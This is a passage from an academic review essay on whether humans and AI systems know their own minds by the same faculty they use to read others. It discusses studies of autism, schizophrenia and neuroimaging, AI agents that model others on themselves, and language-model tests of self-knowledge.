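Any second task might have had this effect, so a third experiment tested two new groups. One heard the same phrases but said whether the speaker was male or female. The other made the same judgment about sentences with the words in reverse order, such as "home at helps never he", which actors had read in a neutral voice. The researchers included the reversed sentences because people might notice a speaker's feelings in normal speech even without being asked.

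| Confidence task | Average d′ | Average meta-d′ | Average of individual ratios | Average meta-d′ divided by average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.31 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 1.34 |
| While judging speakers' states of mind | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| While judging speakers' sex, normal phrases | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| While judging speakers' sex, reversed sentences | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.23 |

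Nicholson and colleagues based their conclusions on the individual ratios. By that measure, only the mindreading task significantly reduced efficiency, and efficiency was lower during that task than during either control task. But an average ratio of 0.02 would mean that the students had almost no idea when they were right, which doesn't fit their average meta-d′ of 1.13. A few extreme ratios probably explain the discrepancy.

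The results differ in the last column of the table, which reduces the influence of such extremes. There, judging the speaker's sex from normal phrases seems to have harmed confidence judgments about as much as judging the speaker's state of mind. The researchers could say that these students were reading the speakers' minds automatically, as they had suspected. If so, the crucial comparison is between the mindreading task and the reversed sentences. Meta-d′ was higher with the reversed sentences, but the difference is small considering how much individual students varied. Emotional speech may simply be more distracting than scrambled words read in a flat voice. Nicholson and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing between new emotion words on every trial may take more attention or memory than repeatedly choosing between "male" and "female".

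The researchers have a good argument for considering the experiments together, because a single system explains both results. If autism damaged two separate mechanisms, this would explain the first experiment, but a mindreading task should not then interfere with non-autistic students' confidence judgments. Goldman's theory can explain the interference, as the researchers acknowledge, but he had predicted that autistic people's knowledge of their own states would be intact.

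A self-first theorist could escape this argument by proposing that autistic people have trouble reading others because autism damages introspection. Nicholson and colleagues say that nobody seems to have defended this view but that their experiments don't rule it out. The experiments also don't distinguish Carruthers's theory from the view that a single faculty reads other minds and can also introspect attitudes.

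### Conflicting results on autism

Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, expected autistic adults to bet less accurately than other adults. After each judgment about dots or lines, 21 autistic adults and 20 others bet up to five pennies on being right. Betting accuracy, measured as the correlation between being right and betting more, was 0.37 in the autistic group and 0.44 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The autistic adults took longer to place their bets, 2.09 seconds compared with 1.83, although they were no slower to judge the dots and lines.

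Whether this counts against a single system depends on what betting measures. If people can bet well without thinking about their own minds, as Nicholson and colleagues concluded a year later, autistic adults should bet as well as anyone else. But Carpenter and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2020 experiments, had treated betting as a measure of metacognition and predicted an impairment. They suggested that autistic adults compensate by reasoning slowly and deliberately about how sure they are. This would explain the delay. It would also explain why non-autistic adults who were better at reading the characters in a film placed their bets faster, while autistic adults showed no such relation. But because both explanations are available, researchers can reconcile a single-system theory with the results whether autistic adults bet worse than others or equally well.

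Studies that ask people to rate their confidence in words have also given mixed results. Carpenter and colleagues found that four of five earlier studies reported less accurate confidence in autistic children, but the few studies of adults disagreed. Autistic children might have a difficulty that they later overcome or learn to work around. One of the adult studies, by Nicholson and colleagues (2019), found that autistic adults were worse at judging their confidence and at reading others, but declined difficult trials as sensibly as anyone else.

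Other researchers have looked for a relation between metacognition and autistic traits in the general population. They usually measure these traits with the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire in which people say how far they agree with 50 statements such as "I find social situations easy". In a separate group of 39 students, Carpenter and colleagues found that those with more autistic traits bet less accurately (r = −0.32). *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically-Developing Populations* contrasts this with the opposite pattern in an earlier study by Williams's group, where autistic children were less accurate than other children but autistic traits made no difference.

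Two experiments on faces linked autistic traits to people's confidence judgments, but neither result is easy to interpret. In *Dissociation between implicit and explicit gaze perception and their metacognitive representations*, people with more autistic traits had less accurate confidence when they judged gaze explicitly (r = −0.34), but not in an implicit version of the task. The measure of accuracy was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no insight. People with fewer traits averaged 0.54 and people with more averaged 0.44, so confidence was a poor guide to correctness in both groups. *Facial mimicry and metacognitive judgments in emotion recognition* reports a stronger relation (r = −0.49) for confidence in recognizing emotions, but the measure it used also depends on how well people do the task, which was itself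 a form of mindreading.

A 2022 analysis by Embon and colleagues found no relation between people's scores on the same questionnaire and the accuracy of their confidence in what they saw. Katyal and Fleming cite it as an exception to the evidence for a link. Together, the studies give some reason to think that autistic children judge their own confidence less accurately, but they don't establish a general loss of self-knowledge that matches the difficulty understanding other minds.

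### Is self-knowledge more impaired than mindreading?

In *Metacognition may be more impaired than mindreading in autism*, Williams, Lind and Happé (2009) agreed with Carruthers that the evidence from autism counts against two independent mechanisms and the view that metacognition comes first. But they thought it favored a single mechanism with two modes of access over Carruthers's own theory.

If autistic people do have more trouble understanding their own minds than other people's, Carruthers needs to explain why. Damage to a faculty used for both should, if anything, leave people better at judging their own minds than other people's, because they have more evidence about themselves. A greater loss of self-knowledge would suggest that something besides the shared faculty has failed. On the theory with two modes of access, this could be the channel that carries information about one's own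 attitudes.

Carruthers could reply that autistic people get more help understanding other people's minds than their own. Parents and teachers often explain to an autistic child why a classmate is upset, and she may work out rules for such cases. They have less reason to explain her own beliefs to her. She could then do better on tests about other people's minds than on tests about her own, even though the same faculty is equally impaired for both.

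It is also hard to say which ability is more impaired, because the answer depends on the tests. In Nicholson and colleagues' first experiment, the difference between the groups was 1.14 standard deviations for describing the triangles, 0.67 for explicit confidence and 0.41 for reading eyes. The impairment in confidence judgements therefore fell between those in the two mindreading tasks. The crayon-box test has a different problem, because an autistic child might pass the self question just by recalling what she had said. Williams and Happé studied this possibility in a separate experiment.

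Bögl, Bayer and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of heart rate feedback and autistic traits on affective mindreading*, tried to give non-autistic people the same evidence about themselves and about someone else. Pairs of participants won or lost money on a wheel of fortune, then rated their own feelings or their partner's. They heard what they believed was that person's heartbeat, which the researchers sometimes secretly sped up. When the heartbeat was faster, participants rated their partner's feelings as more negative than their own. People with more autistic traits distinguished less between the two.

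The researchers had expected that if people interpret themselves as they interpret others, the sound would affect both kinds of rating in the same way. But the participants could also feel their own hearts and their disappointment at losing, so they had less reason to rely on the sound. Bögl and colleagues therefore accept that people might use one mechanism for both but weigh the evidence differently. The experiment doesn't count against Carruthers, because he thinks people can introspect feelings.

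### Schizophrenia as the reverse case

If autism removed mindreading but spared self-knowledge, a disorder that did the reverse would complete the case for two mechanisms. Nichols and Stich propose schizophrenia, because some patients who feel controlled from outside can still read other people's minds.

People with schizophrenia can lack self-knowledge in several ways. A patient may not recognize that she is ill, may feel that someone else moves her arm, or may be unable to tell when her answers are right. The first is related to the third. In their review of brain imaging, Vaccaro and Fleming (2018) cite evidence that patients' insight into their symptoms depends on their metacognitive ability, even after allowing for differences in planning and self-control. But none of this shows that a patient who can read other people has lost direct access to her own beliefs. To show that, researchers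 would have to test the same patients on their own current beliefs and on other people's, with equally difficult questions. The evidence from autism is no stronger, since most studies of autistic children have found that they judge their own confidence less accurately than other children do.

### What brain imaging can add

If people use the same faculty to understand their own minds and other people's, the same parts of the brain should become active in both cases. Vaccaro and Fleming, in *Thinking about thinking: A coordinate-based meta-analysis*, combined 47 studies of metacognition with 2,215 participants. In most of these studies, people lay in a scanner and judged how confident they were about a memory or a decision. Vaccaro and Fleming tested where the reported locations of brain activity clustered more than expected by chance. They compared the result with an automatically generated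 map of the regions that researchers most often associate with mindreading.

Both maps included parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead near the brain's midline. They clearly overlapped in two places there, one lower and one higher. Metacognition also involved regions toward the sides of the frontal lobes and the insula, which is folded deep within the brain and helps monitor the body. Mindreading involved the temporoparietal junction, behind and above the ear, and the tips of the temporal lobes.

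Supporters of either kind of theory could cite this overlap. Researchers have associated the lower region with imagining what one would do in another person's place, which fits Goldman's account. They have associated the higher region with representing mental states regardless of whose they are, which fits the accounts of Carruthers and others who believe in a single faculty.

Neither interpretation is secure, because overlapping activity doesn't establish that the brain is doing the same thing in both tasks. The smallest unit in a typical scan is a cube about three millimeters across, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. One group of neurons could respond to a person's own uncertainty and a neighboring group to someone else's belief, and both would appear in the same place on the scan. Researchers then blur the images and average them over many people, which makes separate areas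 look more alike. Even if the same neurons are active in both tasks, they might be doing something both tasks need, such as recalling a fact or coping with a difficult question. Vaccaro and Fleming acknowledge that activity that seems to follow confidence may instead follow how hard a question is or how long people take to answer it.

Differences in activity are just as hard to interpret. Most of the mindreading studies used stories about people's beliefs, while the metacognition studies asked people about their own memories or decisions, so the maps differ in subject matter as well as in whose mind is being judged. A single faculty would also receive different information in the two cases, perhaps a feeling of effort when people judge their own answers and a hesitant voice when they judge someone else's. Katyal and Fleming suggest that people judge their confidence mainly from private cues,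 such as how easily an answer came, but may use a shared process for cues that anyone can observe, such as how long a person took to respond.

Li, Dai and Jia (2022), in *The difference between metacognition and mindreading*, used more closely matched tasks. Thirty-four students studied 30 pairs of Chinese words, then saw the first word of each pair and predicted how likely they were to remember the second. They also predicted how likely another person, whom they had named, was to remember it. The researchers measured brain activity by shining near-infrared light through the scalp to detect changes in blood oxygen. The right temporoparietal junction was more active when the students thought about the other person, and the right fusiform gyrus, which the researchers connect with retrieving memories, was more active when they thought about themselves.

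Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence for two systems, but a single faculty would produce a similar difference if it relied on memory in one case and on general knowledge of people in the other. A student who wonders whether she will remember a word can try to recall it now, whereas she can't search someone else's memory. The method also can't reach much of the medial prefrontal cortex, where Vaccaro and Fleming found their overlap, so it could have missed activity that the two tasks shared there.

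Disrupting a brain region gives better evidence than recording its activity, because it can show whether people need that region for a task. In *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition*, Kapetaniou, Moisa and colleagues (2025) applied a weak alternating current to the very front of the brain while 39 people did two tasks in a scanner. In one, participants chose between a small payment now and a larger one later, then rated their confidence that they had chosen well. In the other, a character called Jack moved a ball between two hats while Jill was away, and participants said where the ball was or where Jill would think it was.

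The choice between five francs today and ten in three weeks has no objectively right answer, so the researchers measured how well people's confidence matched the strength of their preferences, estimated from each person's other choices. A current that alternated five times a second weakened this match (p = 0.04) but did not affect performance on the questions about Jack and Jill. The scans also showed that the networks involved in the two tasks overlapped only weakly.

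This looks like the reverse dissociation that Nichols and Stich hoped to find in schizophrenia, but the evidence is not yet firm. Kapetaniou and colleagues had predicted that the current would improve metacognition, as it had in an earlier study. They attribute the unexpected result to using a stronger current, and a further experiment with a weaker one suggested an improvement. A control current that alternated ten times a second had no significant effect, but the difference between its effect and that of the slower current was not significant either.

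Carruthers would have a reply even if the result were reliable. The stimulation also weakened communication between the front of the brain and a region that responds to how difficult a choice is. If people use a signal of difficulty to work out how confident they are, interrupting that signal would make them worse at judging themselves without damaging the faculty that interprets it. They don't need the signal to work out where Jill thinks the ball is, so they could still say.

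## What each theory implies for a socially competent AI

A car dealer uses an AI agent to sell vans by messaging buyers. Last week he advertised one van for $9,000, and this morning he cut the price to $8,000. A buyer who has seen only the advertisement asks about the van. The agent correctly predicts that she believes the price is $9,000 and will start by offering slightly less.

The buyer is like the father who hasn't looked inside the crayon box. To predict her offer, the agent has to distinguish the real price from what she believes the price is. It attributes a belief to itself only if it also represents itself as believing that the price is $8,000. The theories disagree about whether the agent needs to represent its own belief, and about whether its success with buyers makes it likely that it can. The theories are about people, so each needs a further assumption before it implies anything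 about the agent.

### If reading others comes first

On Carruthers's account, the agent needs no thoughts about its own mind to predict the buyer's offer. But an agent that can interpret buyers already has most of what it needs to attribute beliefs to itself:

1. According to Carruthers, people learn their own attitudes by interpreting their words, feelings and circumstances with the faculty they use to interpret others.
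2. The agent can work out what a buyer believes from her words and circumstances. The example assumes this.
3. The agent receives a record of its own messages and circumstances. Whether this is true depends on how its developers built it.
4. If it interprets this record as it interprets a buyer's messages, it will attribute beliefs to itself. This step extends Carruthers's claim from people to machines.

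Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, come close to stating the last step. They allow that a language model can introspect by applying a "theory of mind" to its own behavior, as long as the internal state it reports helps cause the report. They take no position on whether people introspect this way.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its sampling temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, was high or low. The model has no direct access to this setting, and it can't have learned it in training because users can change it for each conversation. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called this simple and factual, and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding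 "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

They offer these as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right. When they simply asked the model to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, although it knew that language models have such a setting. It could infer a temperature from a text, but it didn't apply this ability to itself until they prompted it to.

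A temperature isn't a mental state, so the model was not attributing an attitude to itself. But the selling agent could attribute a belief to itself in a similar way, by reading its own message "The van is $8,000 now" as it would read anyone else's and concluding that it believes the price is $8,000.

It could also misread itself. Suppose the dealer will accept $7,500, and the agent tells the buyer that $8,000 is the lowest it can go. If the agent later takes this message at face value, it will wrongly conclude that it believes the limit is $8,000. If it reads the message as suspiciously as a buyer should, it will conclude that the real limit is lower, but not that it is $7,500. It can find the figure in the dealer's instructions, as could anyone else with the file.

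The agent also might not interpret itself at all. If its developers train it only to get good prices, the training will reward accurate predictions about buyers, but it will reward thoughts about the agent's own beliefs only if they help the agent sell vans.

### If access to oneself comes first

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for Goldman and, less clearly, for Harris, simulating others depends on introspecting oneself. If the agent works this way, it pretends to have seen only the advertisement and to want the van. It reaches a pretend decision to offer $8,700, recognizes this as a decision, and attributes it to the buyer. To do this, it has to represent itself, at least for a moment, as having decided something.

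On Goldman's account of simulation, if the agent reads buyers by introspective simulation, it has access to some of its own states. But good predictions alone don't show that it has this access, because it could make them in another way. A language model has learned from many stories and forum posts in which people act on outdated information, and it could have picked up from them that someone who has seen an old advertisement will expect the old price. An agent trained on records of past sales could learn the same thing, and neither would need to consult its own decisions.

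In *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs*, Browning and Veit suggest that future social robots may well need to introspect to make sense of people. They argue that social life has largely shaped human minds, so robots designed to meet the same challenges may develop something like human introspection. This assumes that people meet those challenges by introspecting, which Carruthers denies. Robots might also meet them in some other way. Browning and Veit warn that even an AI that matched people on tests of introspection might work very differently.

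*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) proposes, as a design principle, that a machine with no evidence about another agent should simulate that agent using its own thinking process. The machine needs some starting point for agents it has never encountered, and children seem to start from their own reasoning. But following this principle would not necessarily give the machine self-knowledge, because it can run a process without identifying the result as its own decision.

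### Agents that use themselves as a model

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents of this kind. In one of their games, two agents move around a grid of 64 squares that holds four coins in each of three colors. The game assigns each agent a color that its partner can't see. At the end, both agents receive the same reward, which is calculated by squaring the number of coins they collected in each color, adding the squares for the two assigned colors, and subtracting the square for the third. If they collect three coins in each assigned color and one in the third, they each get 9 + 9 − 1 = 17 points. Each agent sees only its own color, so it has to infer its partner's color from the partner's moves to tell which of the other two colors will add points and which will subtract them.

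Each agent chooses its moves with a neural network whose inputs are the state of the board, the goal of the player who is moving and the goal of the other player. On its own turn, the agent enters its own goal and its best guess at its partner's. To improve the guess, it runs the same network from the partner's position, with the two goals swapped. The network then gives a probability for each move the partner might make, and the agent adjusts its guess to make the partner's actual move more probable. If the partner walks past an orange coin to reach a cyan one, the agent shifts its guess toward cyan.

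Across three games, the agents that modeled others on themselves settled on the right goal about 60 to 80 percent of the time. Raileanu and colleagues also trained agents to predict a partner's next move from its past behavior, without running their own decision process. In the coin game, these prediction-trained agents got about half of the moves right, but they collected as many coins of the harmful color as of their partner's color. In a competitive game, they lost to the agents that modeled others on themselves about 75 to 80 percent of the time.

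The method had a smaller advantage in a third game, in which one agent had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other went through. An agent could use its own network to understand a partner in the other role only if it had learned to play both roles. The selling agent would face the same problem if it had only sold vans, because it would have no buyer's decision process to run. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) explicitly assumes that an agent's own rewards and policy approximate those of the agent it is modeling. This assumption can fail badly in a negotiation, where a higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense.

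In Raileanu and colleagues' model, an agent never classifies anything as its own goal or decision, although they describe it as asking itself what its own goal would be if it had acted as the other player did. Their notation labels one of the network's inputs as the agent's own goal, but when the agent models its partner, that input holds the partner's goal. The input therefore represents the goal of whoever is moving, not specifically the agent's own.

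This is close to Gordon's account of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that in simulation, the simulator's brain serves as the model but the simulator as a person does not. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, proposes that people initially share inputs between themselves and others in an "agent-neutral" form, which reduces their need to attribute mental states explicitly. A selling agent that worked this way might start with $8,000 as the price for everyone, then correct it for a buyer who has seen only the advertisement.

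If Gordon is right, we can't tell from the agent's success at predicting buyers whether it can attribute beliefs to itself, because an agent that can't might predict them just as well. But simulation does give it an easy way to predict its own behavior. It can run its decision process on an offer of $7,800 to find out whether it would accept. *Looking Inward* (2024) and *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) count some knowledge of how one would behave as introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers to call it self-modeling or self-simulation, and reserves "introspection" for access to a model's internal states. The narrower use is clearer here, because the agent can learn that it would accept $7,800 without thinking about what it believes or wants.

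### Later versions

The 2018 agents could not have handled the buyer's mistake about the van, because both players saw the whole board and so never had false beliefs about it. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) describes an agent that keeps its own beliefs about the world separate from its estimate of another agent's beliefs, and plans by working out what the other agent would choose. Such an agent could store $8,000 as the van's price and $9,000 as the price the buyer believes, and would need to label only the $9,000 as somebody's belief.

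*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) used an agent as a model for the harder problem of telling which things in a scene are agents. The researchers trained one program to collect food on a grid and another to reach the grid's lower-left edge. A third program started with the food collector's settings and watched the edge seeker move alongside a decoy that wandered at random. It tried to predict what would happen next by assuming that an agent was acting, and it was penalized for moving far from its original settings. Over five runs, it learned to imitate the edge seeker far better than a random walk would, and nearly as well as a program trained for the task.

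To succeed, the program had to ignore the decoy, whose movements made little sense as the actions of an agent like the food collector. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it only in a small, fully visible world with one decoy, and that they chose a starting program similar in structure to the one it had to understand. The "self" in this experiment is a set of starting values for a network, which the program uses without representing anything as its own.

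### If there are two mechanisms

Nichols and Stich's theory has no clear implication for the agent either. Their monitoring mechanism would turn "the van costs $8,000" into "I believe that the van costs $8,000". An agent could have this mechanism and understand nothing about buyers, or lack it and still be excellent with them. The theory of a single faculty with direct information about its owner's beliefs has no clear implication either, since developers might build the faculty without the direct channel.

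However, Nichols and Stich also accept that people can use their theory of mind to form beliefs about themselves. If they are right, an agent that is good at reading buyers might still learn to interpret itself, even though it couldn't detect its own beliefs directly. So the mindreading-first argument needs only the claim that an ability to interpret others can also work on oneself, not Carruthers's stronger claim that people have no direct access to their attitudes.

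### When the buyer is wrong about the agent

Suppose instead that the buyer thinks the agent is desperate to sell the van today, when it is in no hurry. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) describes agents whose model of a partner includes what the partner believes about them. With such a model, the selling agent could predict that she will make a low offer and wait. In doing so, it would represent itself as someone she attributes a desire to.

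The agent still wouldn't need to know what it really wants unless it had to recognize that she is mistaken, perhaps to correct her or take advantage of her error. It would then have to compare the desire she attributes to it with its actual desire, which seems to require some representation of its own desire under either theory. Recognizing this kind of mistake is therefore better evidence of self-representation than recognizing a mistake about the price. It isn't evidence of introspection, because the agent might have learned from the dealer's instructions that it is in no hurry.

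### Do theories about people apply to machines?

Carruthers thinks people lack direct access to their decisions because the brain doesn't broadcast them. A developer could connect an artificial agent's record of its decisions to the part of the agent that answers questions about them. His argument that evolution had little reason to produce such a connection doesn't apply to a machine whose developers want one.

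Browning and Veit suggest asking what kinds of introspection would be useful to a machine with a particular purpose. They discuss a proposal by the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish that AIs might benefit from many separate, distributed forms of introspection to deal with attacks from outside. A machine could develop self-monitoring for this reason without being able to read other minds.

*Introspection in LLMs*, an online essay, assumes that introspection means the same thing in people, animals and AI, even if it works differently in each, so that researchers can apply earlier concepts and behavioral findings to language models. This assumption is reasonable for definitions and tests, but it doesn't justify predictions that depend on how human brains work, such as the prediction that damage to mindreading will also damage self-knowledge.

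Goldman's conditional argument applies to machines too, but only because introspective simulation includes introspection by definition. The mindreading-first argument is riskier because it assumes that an ability developed on other people's words will also work on the machine's own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether language models have privileged access, meaning that they know more about themselves than an observer could. This evidence doesn't count against the mindreading-first argument, which doesn't require such access.

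### "Itself" as one more character

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times. They conclude that it was most likely imitating how people talk about their writing. The selling agent might similarly write "I'm hoping to sell today" because sellers often write that. If it interprets the message, it will attribute a hope to the seller in the conversation. This is a self-attribution only if the agent takes that seller to be itself. The attribution is true only if the agent has some state that works like a hope, for instance by making it more likely to lower the price.

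People rarely have trouble telling which person in a conversation they are, because they experience their own feelings and inner speech differently from other people's words. A language model negotiating a sale for a dealer receives both the buyer's messages and its own as text. Comșa and Shanahan point out that any language model could take over another's conversation and act as if it had been there all along. If the dealer switches to a different model halfway through the sale, the new one may explain why "I" refused $7,800, although the old one made that decision.

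Comșa and Shanahan try to reduce this problem by having the model produce the text and its report about the text in a single response. This makes it more reasonable to treat both as the work of one system, but the model may still be interpreting the text as it would a stranger's. Carruthers could reply that people are no different, since participants in the choice blindness experiments explained choices they had never made. This is a fair defense of the idea that a model can interpret itself as people do, but those participants knew which person they were. A model that is good at following characters in a text may not represent any of them as itself.

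Even when the agent correctly attributes a belief to itself, it may not connect that belief with anything else about itself. It could be negotiating with 300 buyers at once, keen to sell in one conversation and in no hurry in another, with no record linking the two. None of the theories implies that reading other people produces a unified picture of oneself. A mindreading-first account suggests how an agent could acquire one, because people form a picture of someone by interpreting what she does over a long time. The agent may have years of records about a regular customer's budget and bargaining habits. It could build a similar picture of itself if it had comparable records of its own negotiations and some reason to study them.

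## Tests on language models

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a text game to test whether language models can keep track of what they themselves know as well as what others know. The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are opponents. A round usually starts with the players in a room with an empty bag, box and basket. They put objects in the containers, move them around, and come and go. Anyone in the room sees what happens there, while anyone outside learns only who enters or leaves.

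At the end of the round, one player is chosen to say what is in one of the containers. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can ask someone what a container holds or tell someone what it holds, each with a penalty of half a point. It can also pass without a penalty.

Suppose C puts an apple in the box, the model leaves the room, and the model learns that it will have to say what is in the box. It should ask B, who is still in the room, because someone may have moved the apple. If the model never left, it should pass. In another round, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves, and the model sees D replace the apple with a ball. If B has to say what is in the bag, the model should tell B about the ball. If B never left, the model should pass.

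In March 2026, Ackerman reported tests of 28 models released since May 2024 and of ten people. When models had to act without writing out their reasoning, the most recent ones did as well as the people at recognizing what a teammate knew. But none did much better than chance (50 percent) at recognizing their own ignorance. The people did about equally well on both. When models could reason in writing first, the best ones got nearly everything right, and several matched the people on the rounds about their own knowledge.

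On average, the 22 models that Ackerman tested without written reasoning were right 68.1 percent of the time about a teammate's knowledge and 51.9 percent about their own. He gave seven of the more capable models two more tests. In one, he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. In the other, he kept the story but asked whether the model, or B, knew for certain what was in the container. The table gives the average percentage of right answers. The last column covers only six models because one didn't answer in the required form.

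| What the model has to recognize | Acting on the story | Acting on the list | Answering in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows what is in the container | 53.2 | 91.9 | 61.5 |
| Whether its teammate knows | 89.3 | 98.1 | 95.0 |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true | 64.3 | 97.4 | – |
| Whether another player is a teammate or an opponent | 60.9 | 76.6 | – |

With the list, six of the seven models got every round about their own knowledge right, so they evidently understood the rules. But the list supplied most of what they needed to answer. If the model had left the room, the list included what was in the container at that point and a note that things can happen while a player is outside. The models had failed to work this out from the story.

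### Are the two questions equally hard?

The points system gives the model a reason to pass even when it isn't sure. Asking B loses the model half a point but should lead to a right answer, for a net gain of half a point. Passing earns a full point if the apple is still in the box and nothing if it isn't. A model that estimates a 70 percent chance that the apple is still there can expect 0.7 points from passing, so it should pass even if it realizes it might be wrong. It never has this reason to stay silent about the ball, since B will give the wrong answer unless the model tells it about the ball. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, compared these gains in one round and decided to pass.

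The questions in words avoid this problem because the model has no points to save, but the gap hardly shrank. The gap varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat answered 52.5 percent of the questions about itself correctly and all of those about B, while DeepSeek V3.1 got 74.2 and 81.7 percent. Seven of the weakest models averaged 73.8 percent about themselves and 86.4 percent about B. They were worse than the capable models at judging B but better at judging themselves.

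The story also describes what B misses, but it doesn't describe what happens in the room after the model leaves, so the model has to realize that something may have happened there. Readers normally assume that an object stays put unless the story describes it moving, and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned this way in a round it got wrong. However, the rules of the game state that the story will leave out such changes.

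Even so, another of Ackerman's tests suggests that the models do treat themselves differently. In some rounds, B leaves but nobody changes the container's contents, or someone changes them and then changes them back. B's belief is still true, so the model should pass. Most of the capable models often told B anyway. They may have been using the rule that anyone who has left the room doesn't know what is there, which is much like the one Fabricius and colleagues think young children use. This rule gives the right action in every round that tests whether a teammate knows. It would also give the right action when the model itself has left the room, but the models didn't apply it to themselves.

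GPT-5.2-chat showed the clearest contrast. It was right 98.3 percent of the time about whether B's belief was true, so it must have used more than this rule. It scored exactly 50 percent on its own knowledge, the score a model gets by choosing the same action every time.

Ackerman recruited his ten human participants from online groups about AI alignment. He suspects that they were more intelligent and attentive than most people, and he uses their scores only to show that people can do the tasks. His results also all come from one game. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (January 2026) reported that most leading models scored close to chance on two other tests of whether they can track what someone else knows. Recent models may therefore match people at this only in some settings. The newest models Ackerman tested came from Anthropic's 4.6, OpenAI's 5.4 and Google's 3.1 series, and he recommends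 repeating the tests as companies release new models.

A more basic difficulty is that the model has read the whole story, and to answer correctly it must treat "you" as a character who sees only part of what happens. A model could fail to do this and still recognize real gaps in what it knows. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes earlier research on a model that seemed to use one mechanism to judge whether it knew of a person or thing and another to retrieve the facts. A model could also succeed at the game by treating "you" as just another character. Researchers could test this by telling the same stories about a player called A and asking the model, as an onlooker, whether A knows what is in the box. If it did much better this way than when A was "you", the difficulty would lie in taking the role.

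### Which theories fit the game?

Models that did well on one test about other players usually did well on the others, but their scores on their own knowledge didn't correlate with anything else. Almost every model scored close to 50 percent on its own knowledge, so these scores varied too little to reveal much correlation, and the result is only weak support for Nichols and Stich's separate mechanisms. The separation between the two kinds of score was much less apparent among models that reasoned in writing.

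A single faculty that interprets everyone should have done about equally well on both questions, because the story gives the same kind of evidence about both players. It describes "you" leaving the room just as it describes B leaving. So the results count against assuming that a model that can interpret others will automatically interpret itself. They do not show that Carruthers is wrong about people, who get constant practice at interpreting themselves.

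The game doesn't test Goldman's theory directly, because his simulator has to recognize her own pretend beliefs and decisions but doesn't have to notice what she doesn't know. Gordon's theory fits the results obtained without written reasoning rather well. A model that simulated as he describes would treat the story's facts as the way the world is and correct them only for B, so it would judge B well but overlook its own ignorance.

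The improvement with written reasoning suggests an explanation closer to Carruthers's, because a model that writes out its reasoning has something like inner speech to interpret. In a round it got right, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it had left the room, that the other players could have moved the stapler, and that it wouldn't know if they had. It then asked B.

But DeepSeek-R1 worked this out from the story and the rules, as it could have done for any player who had left. It did not treat its earlier sentences as signs of what it believed. Its approach is closer to Ryle's idea that people learn about themselves the same way they learn about others. Written reasoning might also help just by letting the model work through a hard problem in steps. It improved older models' judgments about other players too, as one would expect if it helps with reasoning in general. To separate these explanations,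 researchers could give a model another model's written reasoning about the same round. If this helped as much as the model's own reasoning, the benefit would not depend on who wrote it.

Models that referred to themselves as "I" in their reasoning tended to do better on the rounds about their own knowledge than models that wrote "you". Very frequent use of "I" coincided with repeated claims to know the answer. Writing "I" may help a model take the player's limited point of view, but models that write this way may also differ in other ways. DeepSeek-R1 got one round wrong while writing "you" and another while writing "I". Instructing a single model to use one word or the other would be a better test.

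Ackerman also made some rounds harder by describing more events or by making players' beliefs change more often. Extra events had little consistent effect on models without written reasoning, but extra belief changes lowered these models' scores for reasoning about other players. This suggests that they were tracking what the others believed. Models that reasoned in writing showed a similar effect for other players but not for themselves. Ackerman takes this as a tentative sign that these models succeed at judging their own knowledge in some other way.

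### Predicting one's own behavior

In Ackerman's game, the model can find everything it needs in the text. Other researchers have tested whether models have privileged access to facts about themselves. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, these models predicted their own behavior better than other models trained to predict it. Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had privileged access.

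Siyuan Song and colleagues challenged this kind of conclusion in 2025. They found that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and that a model had no advantage in predicting itself beyond what similarity explains. Likewise, a woman might predict her identical twin's choices almost as well as her own because they think alike, even without access to her twin's mind.

Even a real advantage in self-prediction would not establish introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that Binder's models could have been simulating their usual process, much as the agent selling the van could predict its reply to an offer without thinking about what it wants. So predicting oneself, accessing one's current states, and representing oneself as an agent with beliefs and goals are different abilities. The game comes closest to testing the third,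 but only for a character in a story.

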